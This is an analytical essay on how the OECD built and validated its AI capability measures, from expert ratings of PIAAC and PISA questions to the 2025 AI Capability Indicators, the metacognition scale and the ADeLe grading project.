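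The OECD tried to fix the numeracy exercise by giving the four specialists more information about PIAAC, nine sample questions and an instruction to describe a single system that could handle the whole test. The four understood the task the same way, but one gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones and two were in between. This time they disagreed because of the year of preparation that the instructions allowed. Three reasoned that the field was moving so fast that a team would succeed within the year. The fourth rated existing techniques, which could not yet pass the test, though he also expected them to pass within about a year. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MATH, then a leading benchmark for mathematical reasoning, gave the lowest average rating of the four.

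### A larger group rates PISA science

With so few raters, different people might have given a different result. The OECD tested this in 2022 with 20 published science questions from PISA and described the experiment in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). Twelve experts who already knew the project rated the questions and discussed them as before. A larger group of new people then filled in the survey once, without contact with one another.

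Recruiting experts was hard. In the volume's chapter on collecting expert judgement, Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the OECD approached 189 people, of whom 63 showed interest and 33 completed the survey. Fifteen of the 33 were graduate students. The established researchers were randomly offered EUR 800, co-authorship, both or neither. More than half of those offered only the money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

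One of the raters was probably Bao Sheng (Aiden) Loe of the University of Cambridge, who co-wrote the chapter on this study with many others. If so, he would be the sixth Cambridge researcher to have worked on the project.

For PISA the OECD reported average confidence instead of a majority vote, so the figures are not comparable with the 80% for literacy.

| Difficulty of the science questions | 12 experts who knew the project | 33 new raters |
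|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The OECD judged the two sets of results similar and concluded that more experts add nothing of value. That conclusion seems too strong. The new raters were less confident at every level, by 11 points on the hardest questions. The science questions are also mostly text, and even small groups had roughly agreed on that kind of material. Individual raters' averages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 15 to 17 points in literacy and science, but 35 points in the 2021 numeracy exercise. No large group rated numeracy, where the results depended most on which experts took part.

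### Tasks from occupational exams

School-style questions are a poor guide to whether AI could do a job, so the OECD also tried practical tasks from the exams that certify workers. These tasks are standardised and, as Staneva points out in her chapter on them, describe the work precisely and in context. Twelve experts rated AI and robotics on 13 such tasks from six occupations in July 2022, according to the overview in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. For example, a nurse has to move a paralysed patient, a product designer has to design a new lid for a container, and an administrative assistant has to review and summarise a set of emails. This time the instructions set no limit on money or time, but the imagined system had to use established techniques.

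Each task combines several abilities and happens in a setting that the exam can only partly describe. A computer scientist who knows how robots grasp objects may also not know how a nurse lifts a patient. In September 2022 the experts therefore rated AI on the same 13 tasks again, this time judging it separately on each capability a task requires. The OECD hoped this would focus them on the technology rather than the details of the workplace.

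Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that the two exercises pointed to AI's strength in basic reasoning and language processing. But the ratings again varied considerably. The second exercise probably mattered more for its format than for its results, since it rated AI one capability at a time, much as the OECD later did with its nine scales.

### How many experts, and what to do when they disagree

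Baret and his co-authors distinguish two ways of getting one answer from many people. In the "behavioural" approach, a small group talks until it reaches a shared view. This suits complicated questions and mixed groups but risks groupthink. In the "mathematical" approach, people answer alone and the organisers average the results, which cancels out some random error but gives a well-informed rater no more say than anyone else. The OECD mostly combined the two, and after the PISA experiment it decided to stay with small groups of familiar experts, largely for practical reasons. Few people have the knowledge, they are busy, and business secrecy prevents some who work for companies from taking part. Regular updates, perhaps every two to five years, would be expensive even with a small group.

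Baret and colleagues recommend telling raters what the test measures, how it measures it and what makes a question hard, with examples. They also recommend having raters describe the AI system they have in mind before they start. Each revision of the instructions removed some misunderstandings, but every addition gives raters more to read before an already long task.

When the experts' ratings differed, the OECD looked at their explanations and discussions. It usually found that they agreed about what AI could and couldn't do but had understood the questions differently. Baret and colleagues think consensus is highly desirable because the capabilities of existing technology ought to be knowable. They also think policymakers should be told if experts really are divided.

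This seems sensible, but agreement in a meeting is weaker evidence than agreement in separate answers. People in a meeting can see who is senior and which way the conversation is going, and the Delphi method tries to avoid those influences. Baret and colleagues report that raters often said in the meetings how they would change their answers. Without a second round of ratings, no one can tell how far the group would have converged, or on what answers. It also leaves a ministry with a description of AI's abilities but no reliable figure to compare with the skills of its adults.

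### How the ratings compare with what AI could do

In 2023 the OECD had researchers give PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science directly to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts had rated sixteen of the science questions the year before, so their ratings could be checked against the answers of GPT-3.5, which was released shortly before the survey.

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly, including all those at Levels 1 and 2. The experts had been confident that AI could answer 11 of those 12, and gave the other an average rating of 47%. They had also thought AI likely to answer two of the four questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, rating them at 55% and 62%. The OECD takes this as evidence that experts can judge current AI correctly, even if they are often unsure.

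The evidence is weaker than it sounds. If an average rating above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, but someone who predicted success on every question would have been right about 12. The experts' average ratings for the three questions they got wrong were close to 50%, so they were at least unsure about those. The comparison is also slightly unfair to them, because they were rating a system that engineers had prepared for the test, and GPT-3.5 had no such preparation. The system they imagined might have answered a question that GPT-3.5 failed.

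The experts' forecasts for 2026 allow a check over a longer period. In 2016 three of the pilot's raters, Davis, Forbus and the psychologist Art Graesser, predicted how AI would do in 2026. They expected it to answer 91% of Level 3 questions and 80% of the hardest questions in literacy, and 86% and 40% in numeracy. These three were the group's most sceptical members about numeracy, and their 40% for 2026 was lower than what the full group thought AI could already do in 2016. In 2021 most of the 11 raters predicted that AI would pass every question in both tests by 2026, and the four specialists predicted the same for numeracy.

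The later forecast looks right. Current models can read charts and photographs as well as text, and they do mathematics far harder than anything in PIAAC. Even the raters who gave AI very low ratings in 2021 mostly did not deny that these abilities were coming. The OECD suggests that researchers are more used to looking five years ahead because they do so in grant applications. Forecasting was also easier in 2021 because language models already existed and the direction of progress was clear.

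For someone planning a curriculum, the forecasts were arguably more useful than the ratings of current AI. In numeracy, raters put AI anywhere between 0% and 100% in 2021, but they could still agree on where it would be in 2026. However, a forecast of 100% implies that PIAAC will soon stop measuring progress, because AI would already be able to answer every question.

### From rating answers to choosing tests

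By the end of these exercises, the OECD had concluded that expert judgements about individual test questions could not be its main source of evidence. Collecting them took too much time and money to repeat regularly, and the ratings remained unstable even when the experts agreed in discussion. The experts also kept justifying their ratings with benchmark results they happened to know, so the ratings were partly based on recalled benchmark results, and it made sense to consult the benchmarks directly.

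The OECD had started to explore this in 2021. It had to pick good benchmarks out of hundreds, sort them by the ability they test, and combine them into a few measures that a non-expert could compare with human skills. It commissioned different experts to work on each task. For example, Yvette Graham of Trinity College Dublin, one of the PIAAC raters, reviewed the main language benchmarks and combined them into a single measure with links to human performance.

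Cohn and Hernández-Orallo were responsible for choosing the benchmarks. They propose describing every benchmark, competition or dataset by 18 properties, called facets, in three groups: validity, consistency and fairness to different AI systems. A rubric explains how to choose the value for each facet, and some values are preferable to others. A test with good values on many facets is a candidate for measuring the state of AI, while one with poor values is best left out, even if developers often quote its scores.

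Cohn and colleagues presented the method at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022. For the OECD volume, four raters applied it to 36 tests from different areas of AI. The resulting profiles could help with several of the problems that Hernández-Orallo raised in 2021, since they record weaknesses in a test that a score doesn't show. But they describe only the test, so they don't measure how capable an AI system is or compare its score with a person's.

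The method also relies on expert judgement, because people assign the values and can disagree. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo therefore also report how far the four raters agreed on each facet. Their raters had an easier task than the PIAAC raters, though, because they judged existing tests, whose questions and scoring rules others could check, whereas each PIAAC rater had to imagine the system being judged.

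For the next stage, in 2023 and 2024, the OECD planned to combine benchmark results with expert judgement, which would cover tasks that had no good benchmark. A benchmark might be missing because the task had little commercial value, or because it was so far beyond current AI that nobody had bothered to write one.

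## How were the 2025 AI Capability Indicators built, and what did they find?

For the nine AI Capability Indicators, the OECD stopped asking experts about individual test questions and asked them to describe whole areas of ability. About 30 experts drafted the scales, 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024, and the OECD set the ratings that November. AI reached level 3 on four scales and level 2 on the other five. The evidence behind the ratings varied from one scale to another. One team surveyed 120 applications, while another expert worked mainly from how AI systems are designed.

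### Drafting and review

The core group consisted of computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and most worked in small teams. Forbus and Kyllonen wrote the scale for problem solving, and Graham, Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the one for language. Fourteen people worked on social interaction. The OECD names only Elena Messina for manipulation and only Christian Lebiere for knowledge, learning and memory.

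Each scale combines several factors that make tasks harder for machines. For manipulation, these include the movements required, the object, the surroundings and constraints such as time. The OECD wanted each level to differ in kind from the one below. On the manipulation scale, a typical level 1 task is moving cereal boxes from places the robot has been taught. Typical tasks at the higher levels are putting toy blocks in a container (level 2), setting a table (level 3), unloading a dishwasher (level 4) and helping someone get dressed (level 5).

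The scales run from level 1, which covers solved problems where machines are often faster and more accurate than people, to level 5, which covers every aspect of the human ability. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but many of the higher levels have no reliable measures, so the experts estimated AI's performance on those.

The OECD argues that human abilities change little, so a framework based on them should stay informative for longer than a benchmark. This is a fair argument for level 5, but the lower levels are based on what is difficult for AI, which can change quickly. If engineers solve a level 4 problem before a level 3 problem, the levels are in the wrong order.

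The project also consulted people outside the core group about robotics. The organisers of the *Special Meeting on Assessment of Robotics Capabilities*, a workshop linked to the project, planned to have roboticists propose performance levels in areas such as navigation, dexterity and perception, and link these levels to benchmarks.

The 25 reviewers came from AI, psychology and education. Some judged whether the framework was comprehensive, and others assessed individual scales in their own field. The OECD also thanks Ernest Davis, who had doubted in 2021 that measuring abilities was the right approach, for a review or advice. The OECD revised the scales after the review and published the remaining weaknesses as limitations of a beta version.

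### What it takes to reach a level

AI's rating on a scale is the highest level at which its performance is robust and reliable. In the chapter on method, the OECD writes that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, but in the overview of results it requires only most of them.

For language, the experts placed large language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because the models had most of the level 3 capabilities but reasoned poorly, couldn't learn as they went along and sometimes hallucinated (stated false information as fact). The OECD gave them level 3 because they met most of the description, but under the stricter rule they would have been rated level 2.

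Each rating also applies to the best kind of AI available for that ability, which may be a language model, a robot or an older rule-based program. The nine ratings therefore don't describe any single system or typical products. In vision, for example, AI is at level 3, but half the applications the experts examined were at level 2.

The table gives the level in the OECD's overview, the level in the fuller description of each scale, and the main evidence.

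| Indicator | Overview | Fuller description | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Roughly 3 | Major benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems on seven dimensions |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 for rule-based systems; language models split between 3 and 1 | Five to ten benchmarks per level, adaptable human tests and example systems |
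| Creativity | 3 | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks, with estimates of what each question demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 120 applications and judgements of 32 component capabilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Roughly 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

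The two accounts give different numbers only for metacognition, where the overview gives the lower end of the range. The wording can differ even where the numbers match. In the full language scale, AI at level 3 shows "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning". In the overview's shorter version, this becomes advanced logical and social reasoning. Below the table, the OECD explains that language models struggle with robust reasoning, so an official who reads only the table will overestimate them.

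The OECD explains that the ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 as an indirect result of how it built the scales, so they don't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability in everything. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so AI was bound to end up in the middle. If they had divided the remaining problems more finely, the same systems would have looked further from the top.

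Levels on different scales are hard to compare because the OECD has no common unit for them. The step from level 2 to level 3 in vision, for example, may differ in size from the same step in manipulation. The levels are more useful for tracking one ability over time, as long as their descriptions don't change. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings or with how it distributed capabilities across the five levels.

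### How much evidence is behind each rating

Some of the most systematic evidence is for vision. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that did their task fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, and a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3. Only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5.

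The vision team also broke vision down into 32 capabilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, and collected judgements of how well AI performs each one. A third were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, and a few were at level 4 or below level 1. The OECD regards both results as evidence for level 3.

The lines of evidence point the same way, but they aren't fully independent. The judgements on the 32 components came from the researchers' reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. ChatGPT's answers about computer vision probably draw heavily on the same literature. The three applications at level 4 also need explaining, since the rating is meant to be the highest level that AI reaches reliably. The OECD says that no system's level 4 performance was reliable enough, although the team had chosen the sample partly for robustness.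 The applications may have been robust at their own tasks without showing the range that level 4 requires.

For manipulation, Messina found 11 benchmark tasks that covered one or more of the lower levels, but none that fully covered level 4 or 5. Few manipulation benchmarks have a public ranking that compares systems over time. The lack of higher-level tests matters less for the 2024 rating, because robots were at level 2, where some tests existed. It will matter more as robots improve, since there will be no standard test to show that they have reached level 4. The World Economic Forum's *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (2026) similarly reports that robotics still has no shared measure of dexterity, and that its benchmarks mostly cover simple actions such as stacking blocks or picking objects from a bin in a laboratory.

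There was no comprehensive benchmark for creativity, and the few specialised measures focus on whether a system's output is effective and varied, which is relevant only to the lower levels. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi therefore relied on examples. On their scale, level 1 output is valuable, level 2 output is also novel, and level 3 output is surprising as well. In its overview, the OECD calls language models typical level 2 systems. It justifies the overall rating of level 3 by citing AlphaZero, Google's program for chess and similar board games, which found strategies that surprised people.

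This is weak evidence for a level 3 rating. AlphaZero dates from 2017, and what it does is close to only one of the typical level 3 tasks, winning video games with unexpected strategies. It cannot do the others, which are arguing a point successfully in a political debate and composing an installation that combines visual art and music. The full description of level 3 also mentions integrating ideas across domains. In the fuller account, the OECD says that recent generative models can produce surprising work, but in the next paragraph it says that most of them struggle to.

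The upper levels of creativity will be even harder to test, because they depend on how a work came about. At level 5, a system would decide for itself what to create and when, driven by its own goals. Judges can't tell from a finished novel, however good, whether the system made those decisions itself.

Lebiere assessed knowledge, learning and memory differently, by asking what a system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn. Language models learn from huge datasets during training and then stay largely fixed, which puts them at level 3. Level 4 requires a system to keep learning through contact with the world and to identify gaps in its knowledge. Developers can't raise a rating under this method by preparing for a particular test. But design is only indirect evidence of performance, and two systems with the same design can differ a lot in how well they remember things. Lebiere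 also describes measures that could be developed to assess performance more directly, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learned.

The experts on social interaction had a different difficulty, because people tend to think a machine is responding to them socially even when it isn't. Few benchmarks were suitable, so the team examined well-known systems on seven dimensions, including embodiment, social memory and social perception. The results are not entirely consistent, because the OECD credits ChatGPT with strong social memory but also lists limited social memory among AI's remaining problems. The second statement may refer to AI in general, but the OECD doesn't make this clear.

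Language, by contrast, has thousands of tests. Graham and her co-authors sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. Scores often matched a level, but researchers make their benchmarks harder as AI improves, which can move a task from one level to another. The typical tasks are also a little odd, because dialogue belongs to level 4 while ChatGPT, a system built for dialogue, is at level 3. Presumably level 4 requires much better dialogue, but how much better isn't clear from the label alone.

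For areas without good tests, the OECD planned a panel of experts to answer monthly questions about AI, modelled on a panel of economists run from the University of Chicago. It also opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks for its experts to assess. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission website, invites further evidence on the beta version. These steps should help, though a larger panel won't resolve much if its members interpret the levels differently, as the PIAAC raters did with their test questions.

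### Problem solving and the meaning of one number

An invented example about a bathtub shows roughly how Forbus and Kyllonen's scale works. At level 1, a system receives equations for the water flowing in and out and calculates when the tub will overflow. At level 2, it receives an engineer's description of a tank with a tap and a drain, and works out that the water may rise, fall or settle. At level 3, it can start from a remark such as "the plug leaks a bit and I've left the tap on", and has to turn it into a structured problem by itself. At level 4, nobody describes the problem, so the system might have to notice a damp ceiling, recognise that the tenant upstairs is reluctant to discuss it, and decide what needs fixing. Level 5 adds problems that span several fields and affect one another, such as a dispute that is partly medical and partly legal.

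The scale has four dimensions. Early AI research focused mainly on two of them, the type of solution required and the range of alternatives to consider. According to the OECD, most of the remaining difficulty lies in the other two, the complexity of expert knowledge and the task of turning a messy situation into a problem a system can work on.

The OECD puts symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and logic, at level 2. This category includes planners, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever enter a forbidden state. These programs outperform people in well-defined areas such as logistics, but someone has to state the problem in a form the program accepts.

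Language models accept problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 capability, but they were brittle in late 2024, and the OECD puts them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. It also says that socially interactive agents communicate at level 3 but solve problems at level 1. The experts thought even the preview of o1, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, was too brittle for level 3.

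The published rating of 2 for problem solving comes from symbolic AI and is not an average of 3 and 1, although it looks like one. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the project team, rates language models at level 1 on this scale and leaves out their level 3 ability to accept problems stated in ordinary words.

The rating of 2 means that some kind of AI can reliably solve problems stated in a field's technical terms. That is accurate and fairly useful to a logistics company with programmers, but much less useful to a ministry that wants to know what will happen when office workers start using chatbots, because the rating reflects neither the chatbot's strengths nor its weaknesses. An engineer could have a language model translate a request into formal terms and pass it to a planner, but the result would be only as reliable as the translation, and the rating doesn't measure how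 well such a combination would work.

The scale itself also has a problem. The OECD orders the levels by difficulty and assumes that AI at one level has mastered those below, but language models had reached part of level 3 without mastering level 2. The experts' ratings of PIAAC numeracy had a similar flaw, since AI seemed to do worse on the easiest questions than on slightly harder ones. The OECD answers that a particular system may lack some aspects of a capability because of its design, and that the scales are meant to show the general state of the art. That is a reasonable defence of the rating of 2, but most officials would have learned more from the two separate ratings for language models. The OECD could publish one rating for each dimension and each main type of AI, though this would make the table longer.

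### Weaknesses that the OECD acknowledges

One weakness identified in the review is that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 5 on the manipulation scale means matching a skilled person working under strict time limits, while level 5 on the vision scale means matching ordinary human sight. The creativity scale uses the general population as its standard at level 4 and world-class creators at level 5. An AI system that reached level 4 in both creativity and vision would therefore match most people in creativity but fall short of them in vision.

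The OECD says it will make the baselines more consistent, or deliberately use different ones where the contrast is meaningful. Different baselines make sense for some abilities. An average person is a suitable standard for vision, since almost everyone can see well enough to find a cup, but a ministry may care about both ordinary and exceptional writing. If the baselines differ, the OECD should state the baseline next to each level, because "human equivalence" will mean something different from scale to scale.

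The scales also overlap. Problem solving includes social reasoning, level 4 of knowledge, learning and memory includes recognizing gaps in one's own knowledge, and robotic intelligence draws on almost all the other abilities. A single weakness can therefore lower several ratings, which makes AI's shortcomings look more numerous than they are. Fixing that weakness can likewise raise several ratings, which makes the improvement look broader than it is.

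Some of the overlap is deliberate. The social interaction team included the body because full human interaction is between people with bodies. A body matters for work in a care home, but ChatGPT also scores lower for lacking one, which hardly matters in a job done entirely by text. The OECD plans to manage overlaps in the next version but doesn't say how. It could start with Hernández-Orallo's 2021 rule, which is to separate two abilities whenever a system could have one without the other.

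The scales address hallucination at different levels. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, the problem is solved at level 5. Systems also gain critical thinking at level 5 on the language scale, but on the metacognition scale they begin to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3. These placements don't strictly contradict one another, because a system could check its own claims fairly well and still make some things up. But they don't help a reader judge how close hallucination is to being solved.

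The OECD replies that the experts disagreed about how hard hallucination will be to fix, and that a future version may need to harmonise the levels. It adds that the scales are useful for reminding the public that hallucination is one challenge among many. This is true, but they would still be useful for that if they all placed hallucination at the same level.

The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform misdescribed one of the ratings when it summarized the OECD's technical report in November 2025. It named creativity as an area where AI lags, but the OECD had given creativity a 3, the highest rating any of the nine capabilities received. The platform's description may be closer to what most people would say about AI and art.

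### The draft scale for consciousness

The OECD left a draft scale for consciousness out of the beta release. Ryota Kanai probably drafted it, since he is the only one of the 33 people credited with developing the indicators who is not named on any of the nine published scales. The OECD also thanks two philosophers of mind, Matthias Michel and Eric Schwitzgebel, for reviews or advice.

All three had previously co-authored *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023), which argues for examining existing AI systems in detail in light of the best-supported neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Like Lebiere's method for memory, this approach infers what a system has from how it works.

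Consciousness, in the sense of whether there is any experience behind a system's behaviour, would be hard to divide into five levels. The other scales describe what a system can do, and one can at least imagine a test for most of their levels. But a chatbot can produce convincing sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any. Scientists also disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, so a system might rank high under one and low under another. A ministry of labour would have little use for the result anyway, since job descriptions don't list consciousness as a requirement. The OECD was probably wise to leave the scale out, at least while it was trying to win acceptance for the other nine.

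### Level 5 as a mark of general intelligence

The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Existing definitions are hard to apply. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines a superhuman AGI as a system that outperforms all humans across all tasks, which nobody can test. The OECD's version would let governments check technology companies' claims one ability at a time and see where a system is still weak, which is useful because AI tends to advance unevenly.

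The proposal makes sense only if one system, or one integrated group of systems, has to reach level 5 on all nine scales, so the rating rule would have to change first. The current rule allows the nine ratings to come from different systems. In 2024, for example, AlphaZero supported the rating for creativity and industrial robot arms supported the one for manipulation. Under this rule, nine specialised machines could each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being generally intelligent.

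Level 5 also requires more than any person can do. On the OECD's language scale, a level 5 system can process or learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data. On the social scale, it has unlimited memory and fits seamlessly into any social environment. Most people would meet neither standard, so an AI could match a capable adult in every respect and still not count as human-level. Because there are also physical scales, a system that could do all the work of a lawyer, a mathematician and a programmer would not count as human-level if it couldn't help someone get dressed, even though the OECD's description of AGI mentions only cognitive and social abilities.

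A demanding definition does no harm if its purpose is to deflate exaggerated announcements. But the OECD also wants governments to use the indicators to weigh "AGI-level" risks, and it treats missing level 5 capabilities as evidence against such risks. Whether they are depends on the risk. A system could break into a computer network without being able to handle objects, so a low score for manipulation is not evidence against that danger. To assess a particular risk, a government would need to know which abilities it requires and look at those scales separately.

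## How was the metacognition scale made, and can such scales be tied to test results?

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen came closest to deriving an indicator's rating from test results, with their scale for metacognition and critical thinking. They had benchmark questions graded by how much metacognition they demand, then looked at how often language models answered correctly at each grade. Their prototype was small and its results were mixed. Many of the same people have since applied the idea to thousands of questions in a project called ADeLe. ADeLe predicts a model's successes and failures fairly well, but so far only on written questions with a definite answer.

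### Five levels of demand

The metacognition scale combines three demands that a task can make. The first is critical thinking, which here means choosing a strategy and monitoring whether it works. The second is self-assessment, or judging how likely one is to know a fact or solve a problem. The third is identifying which information the task provides and which is missing. The levels describe tasks without mentioning humans or AI, as Hernández-Orallo recommended in 2021. Most of the OECD's other scales instead describe what an AI system can do.

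| Level | What the task demands | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpreting basic information, where it is clear whether one can answer and the task supplies most details | A robot has to cook vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take |
| 2 | Monitoring one's understanding and making informed guesses about partly familiar matters | An assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products and asks only when in doubt |
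| 3 | Combining familiar and unfamiliar ideas, where the relevant details are subtle | A robot meets a kind of door handle it has never seen and has to look it up or experiment |
| 4 | Actively regulating one's thinking about complex, ambiguous problems in unfamiliar fields | An assistant doing paperwork has to determine whether it has all the attachments or must ask people for them |
| 5 | Managing long tasks with competing goals, including when to delegate, learn something new or give up | An assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to Jason |

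The soup seems much too hard for level 1. The robot has to determine whether it can replace the cream, obtain the ingredients and do all the cooking with the tools in the kitchen, and then estimate how long that will take. These are judgements about its own abilities, which the scale is meant to measure. The task also leaves out most of the details. For example, cooks usually soften the leeks in butter, which also contains a little lactose, and a careful robot would have to notice this without being told. Going by the OECD's descriptions, this is a level 2 or 3 task. It would belong at level 1 only if the robot could look up the answer in a complete list of the dishes it can make.

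The level 5 example, by contrast, is easier than its description suggests. Finding a file and emailing it requires some judgement about what counts as a similar name, but none of the long-term trade-offs in the description. Most office workers would find it easier than the soup. Level 1 is for problems that AI has already solved, so an official who relied on the examples would also conclude that by late 2024 robots could plan a dinner around guests' dietary needs.

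Leaving humans and AI out of the descriptions is hard, at least for self-assessment. At level 1, the subject is either familiar or so specialised that one quickly recognises one's limits, but a subject that is familiar to one test-taker may not be to another. Biochemists can easily judge whether they can answer a question about an obscure enzyme, because they know the answer, and so can most other people, because they know that they don't. The judgement is hardest for someone who once took a course in biochemistry. So the demand depends partly on what the test-taker knows, and no wording of the levels can fully remove this.

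### A prototype with 180 questions

Jiang Chen (2024), in *Metacognition and critical thinking*, tried out an early version of the scale in a bachelor's thesis at València, which Hernández-Orallo supervised and which was part of a collaboration with an OECD expert group. The questions came from three tests in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models:

- Evaluating Information Essentiality (68 questions) tests whether a model can tell which facts it needs. One question is whether Cole, who plays on a school basketball team, is over six feet tall. It is enough to know that everyone on the team is above 6'1", but not that Cole is under seven feet.
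- Known Unknowns (46 questions) tests whether a model recognises that it can't know something, such as what Barack Obama ate for breakfast yesterday.
- VitaminC Fact Verification (66 questions) tests whether a model can tell if a short passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4 graded each question from 1 to 5 for metacognitive demand, using a written rubric. For contrast, it also graded 867 questions from HELM, a broader set of tests, on subjects such as chemistry and econometrics that should need little metacognition. It then rated the general difficulty of all the questions without a rubric. If the metacognition grades predicted success no better than the difficulty ratings, they would probably just be measuring difficulty.

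A question's grades for general difficulty and metacognitive demand can differ a lot. GPT-4 gave "How often did Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails?" the highest score for general difficulty, presumably because nobody knows the answer. But the question's metacognitive demand is very low, since it is easy to see that the right answer is "unknown".

Jiang Chen then trained a program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's grade whether a model would answer it correctly. The table shows how accurate the predictions were. Each figure is the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

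| Grades used for the prediction | GPT-3.5, metacognition questions | GPT-4, metacognition questions | GPT-3.5, HELM questions | GPT-4, HELM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive demand | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| General difficulty | 0.68 | 0.69 or 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

General difficulty was the better predictor on the HELM questions, as one would hope. On the metacognition questions, the special scale had a small advantage for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it did no better or slightly worse, depending on which of the thesis's two figures is correct.

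The results are weaker still when each test is taken separately. On two of the three, the metacognition grades predicted success hardly better than chance (0.50 to 0.54). They did better only on Known Unknowns (0.66 and 0.69), which has just 46 questions, nearly all at the lower levels. Some of the apparent success on the combined set may therefore arise because the grades indicate which test a question belongs to. Jiang Chen concludes that two of the tests mix metacognition with other kinds of difficulty, and warns that such a small sample can give only an indication.

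Seven people also scored 20 of the questions on each of the three demands. Their scores correlated moderately with one another for critical thinking (0.54 on average) and for identifying relevant information (0.49), but only weakly for self-assessment (0.27). The weak agreement on self-assessment is probably because the rubric asked how hard a question would be for "an average respondent", and the raters had to guess what such a person knows. GPT-4's correlation with the raters' average ranged from 0.36 to 0.68. Jiang Chen takes this as support for using GPT-4 as the annotator, which seems generous.

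One of the thesis's examples shows how an unclear question can be mistaken for a demanding one. In a garbled film summary, Jasmine mistrusts Aladdin, and the model has to assess the claim that she mistrusts Iago. The official answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Jiang Chen thinks the claim is false and lists the question as very demanding, but the official answer looks defensible, and the question may be hard mostly because of the unclear writing.

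Based on this work, the OECD rates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, usually below level 3. None of the 180 questions was at level 5, so Jiang Chen estimated success there by extending a straight line through the results for levels 1 to 4. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a system would delegate or abandon a long task at the right time. The OECD's summary of the scale doesn't give the success rate needed to reach each level, so others could rate the same results differently.

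### ADeLe: grading 16,108 questions

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the name of both a set of graded questions and the method behind them. Zhou and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in March 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Ten of the preprint's 25 authors gave a Cambridge address. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says Cambridge led the study, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes it as the work of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and València.

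The project has 18 scales of demand. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and modelling other people's minds, and three of these cover metacognition. Five are for knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two cover other things that make a question harder. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums in a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

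Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Its rubric describes each level and gives three example questions per level. Jiang Chen had recommended such examples after the prototype. In the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

GPT-4o did the grading. For each scale, it received the rubric and a question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5, producing 289,944 ratings in total. Five of the authors checked a sample of 900. Three people rated each one, then discussed the larger disagreements. Their final ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at an average of 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. On a six-level scale, however, 0.86 still allows a typical gap of about one level between two ratings. In one place, the preprint describes this figure as a rank correlation,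 which would be a different and usually stricter measure.

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, and the grades show what those benchmarks contain. A Chinese civil service exam that is meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Hardly any benchmarks require a model to work out what other people think or how objects move in space. An agency can use this information to choose tests before it runs any AI systems.

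### From success rates to an ability

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each demand level and fit a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. The chance of a correct answer at demand level *d* is

P(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* × (*d* − *a*)))

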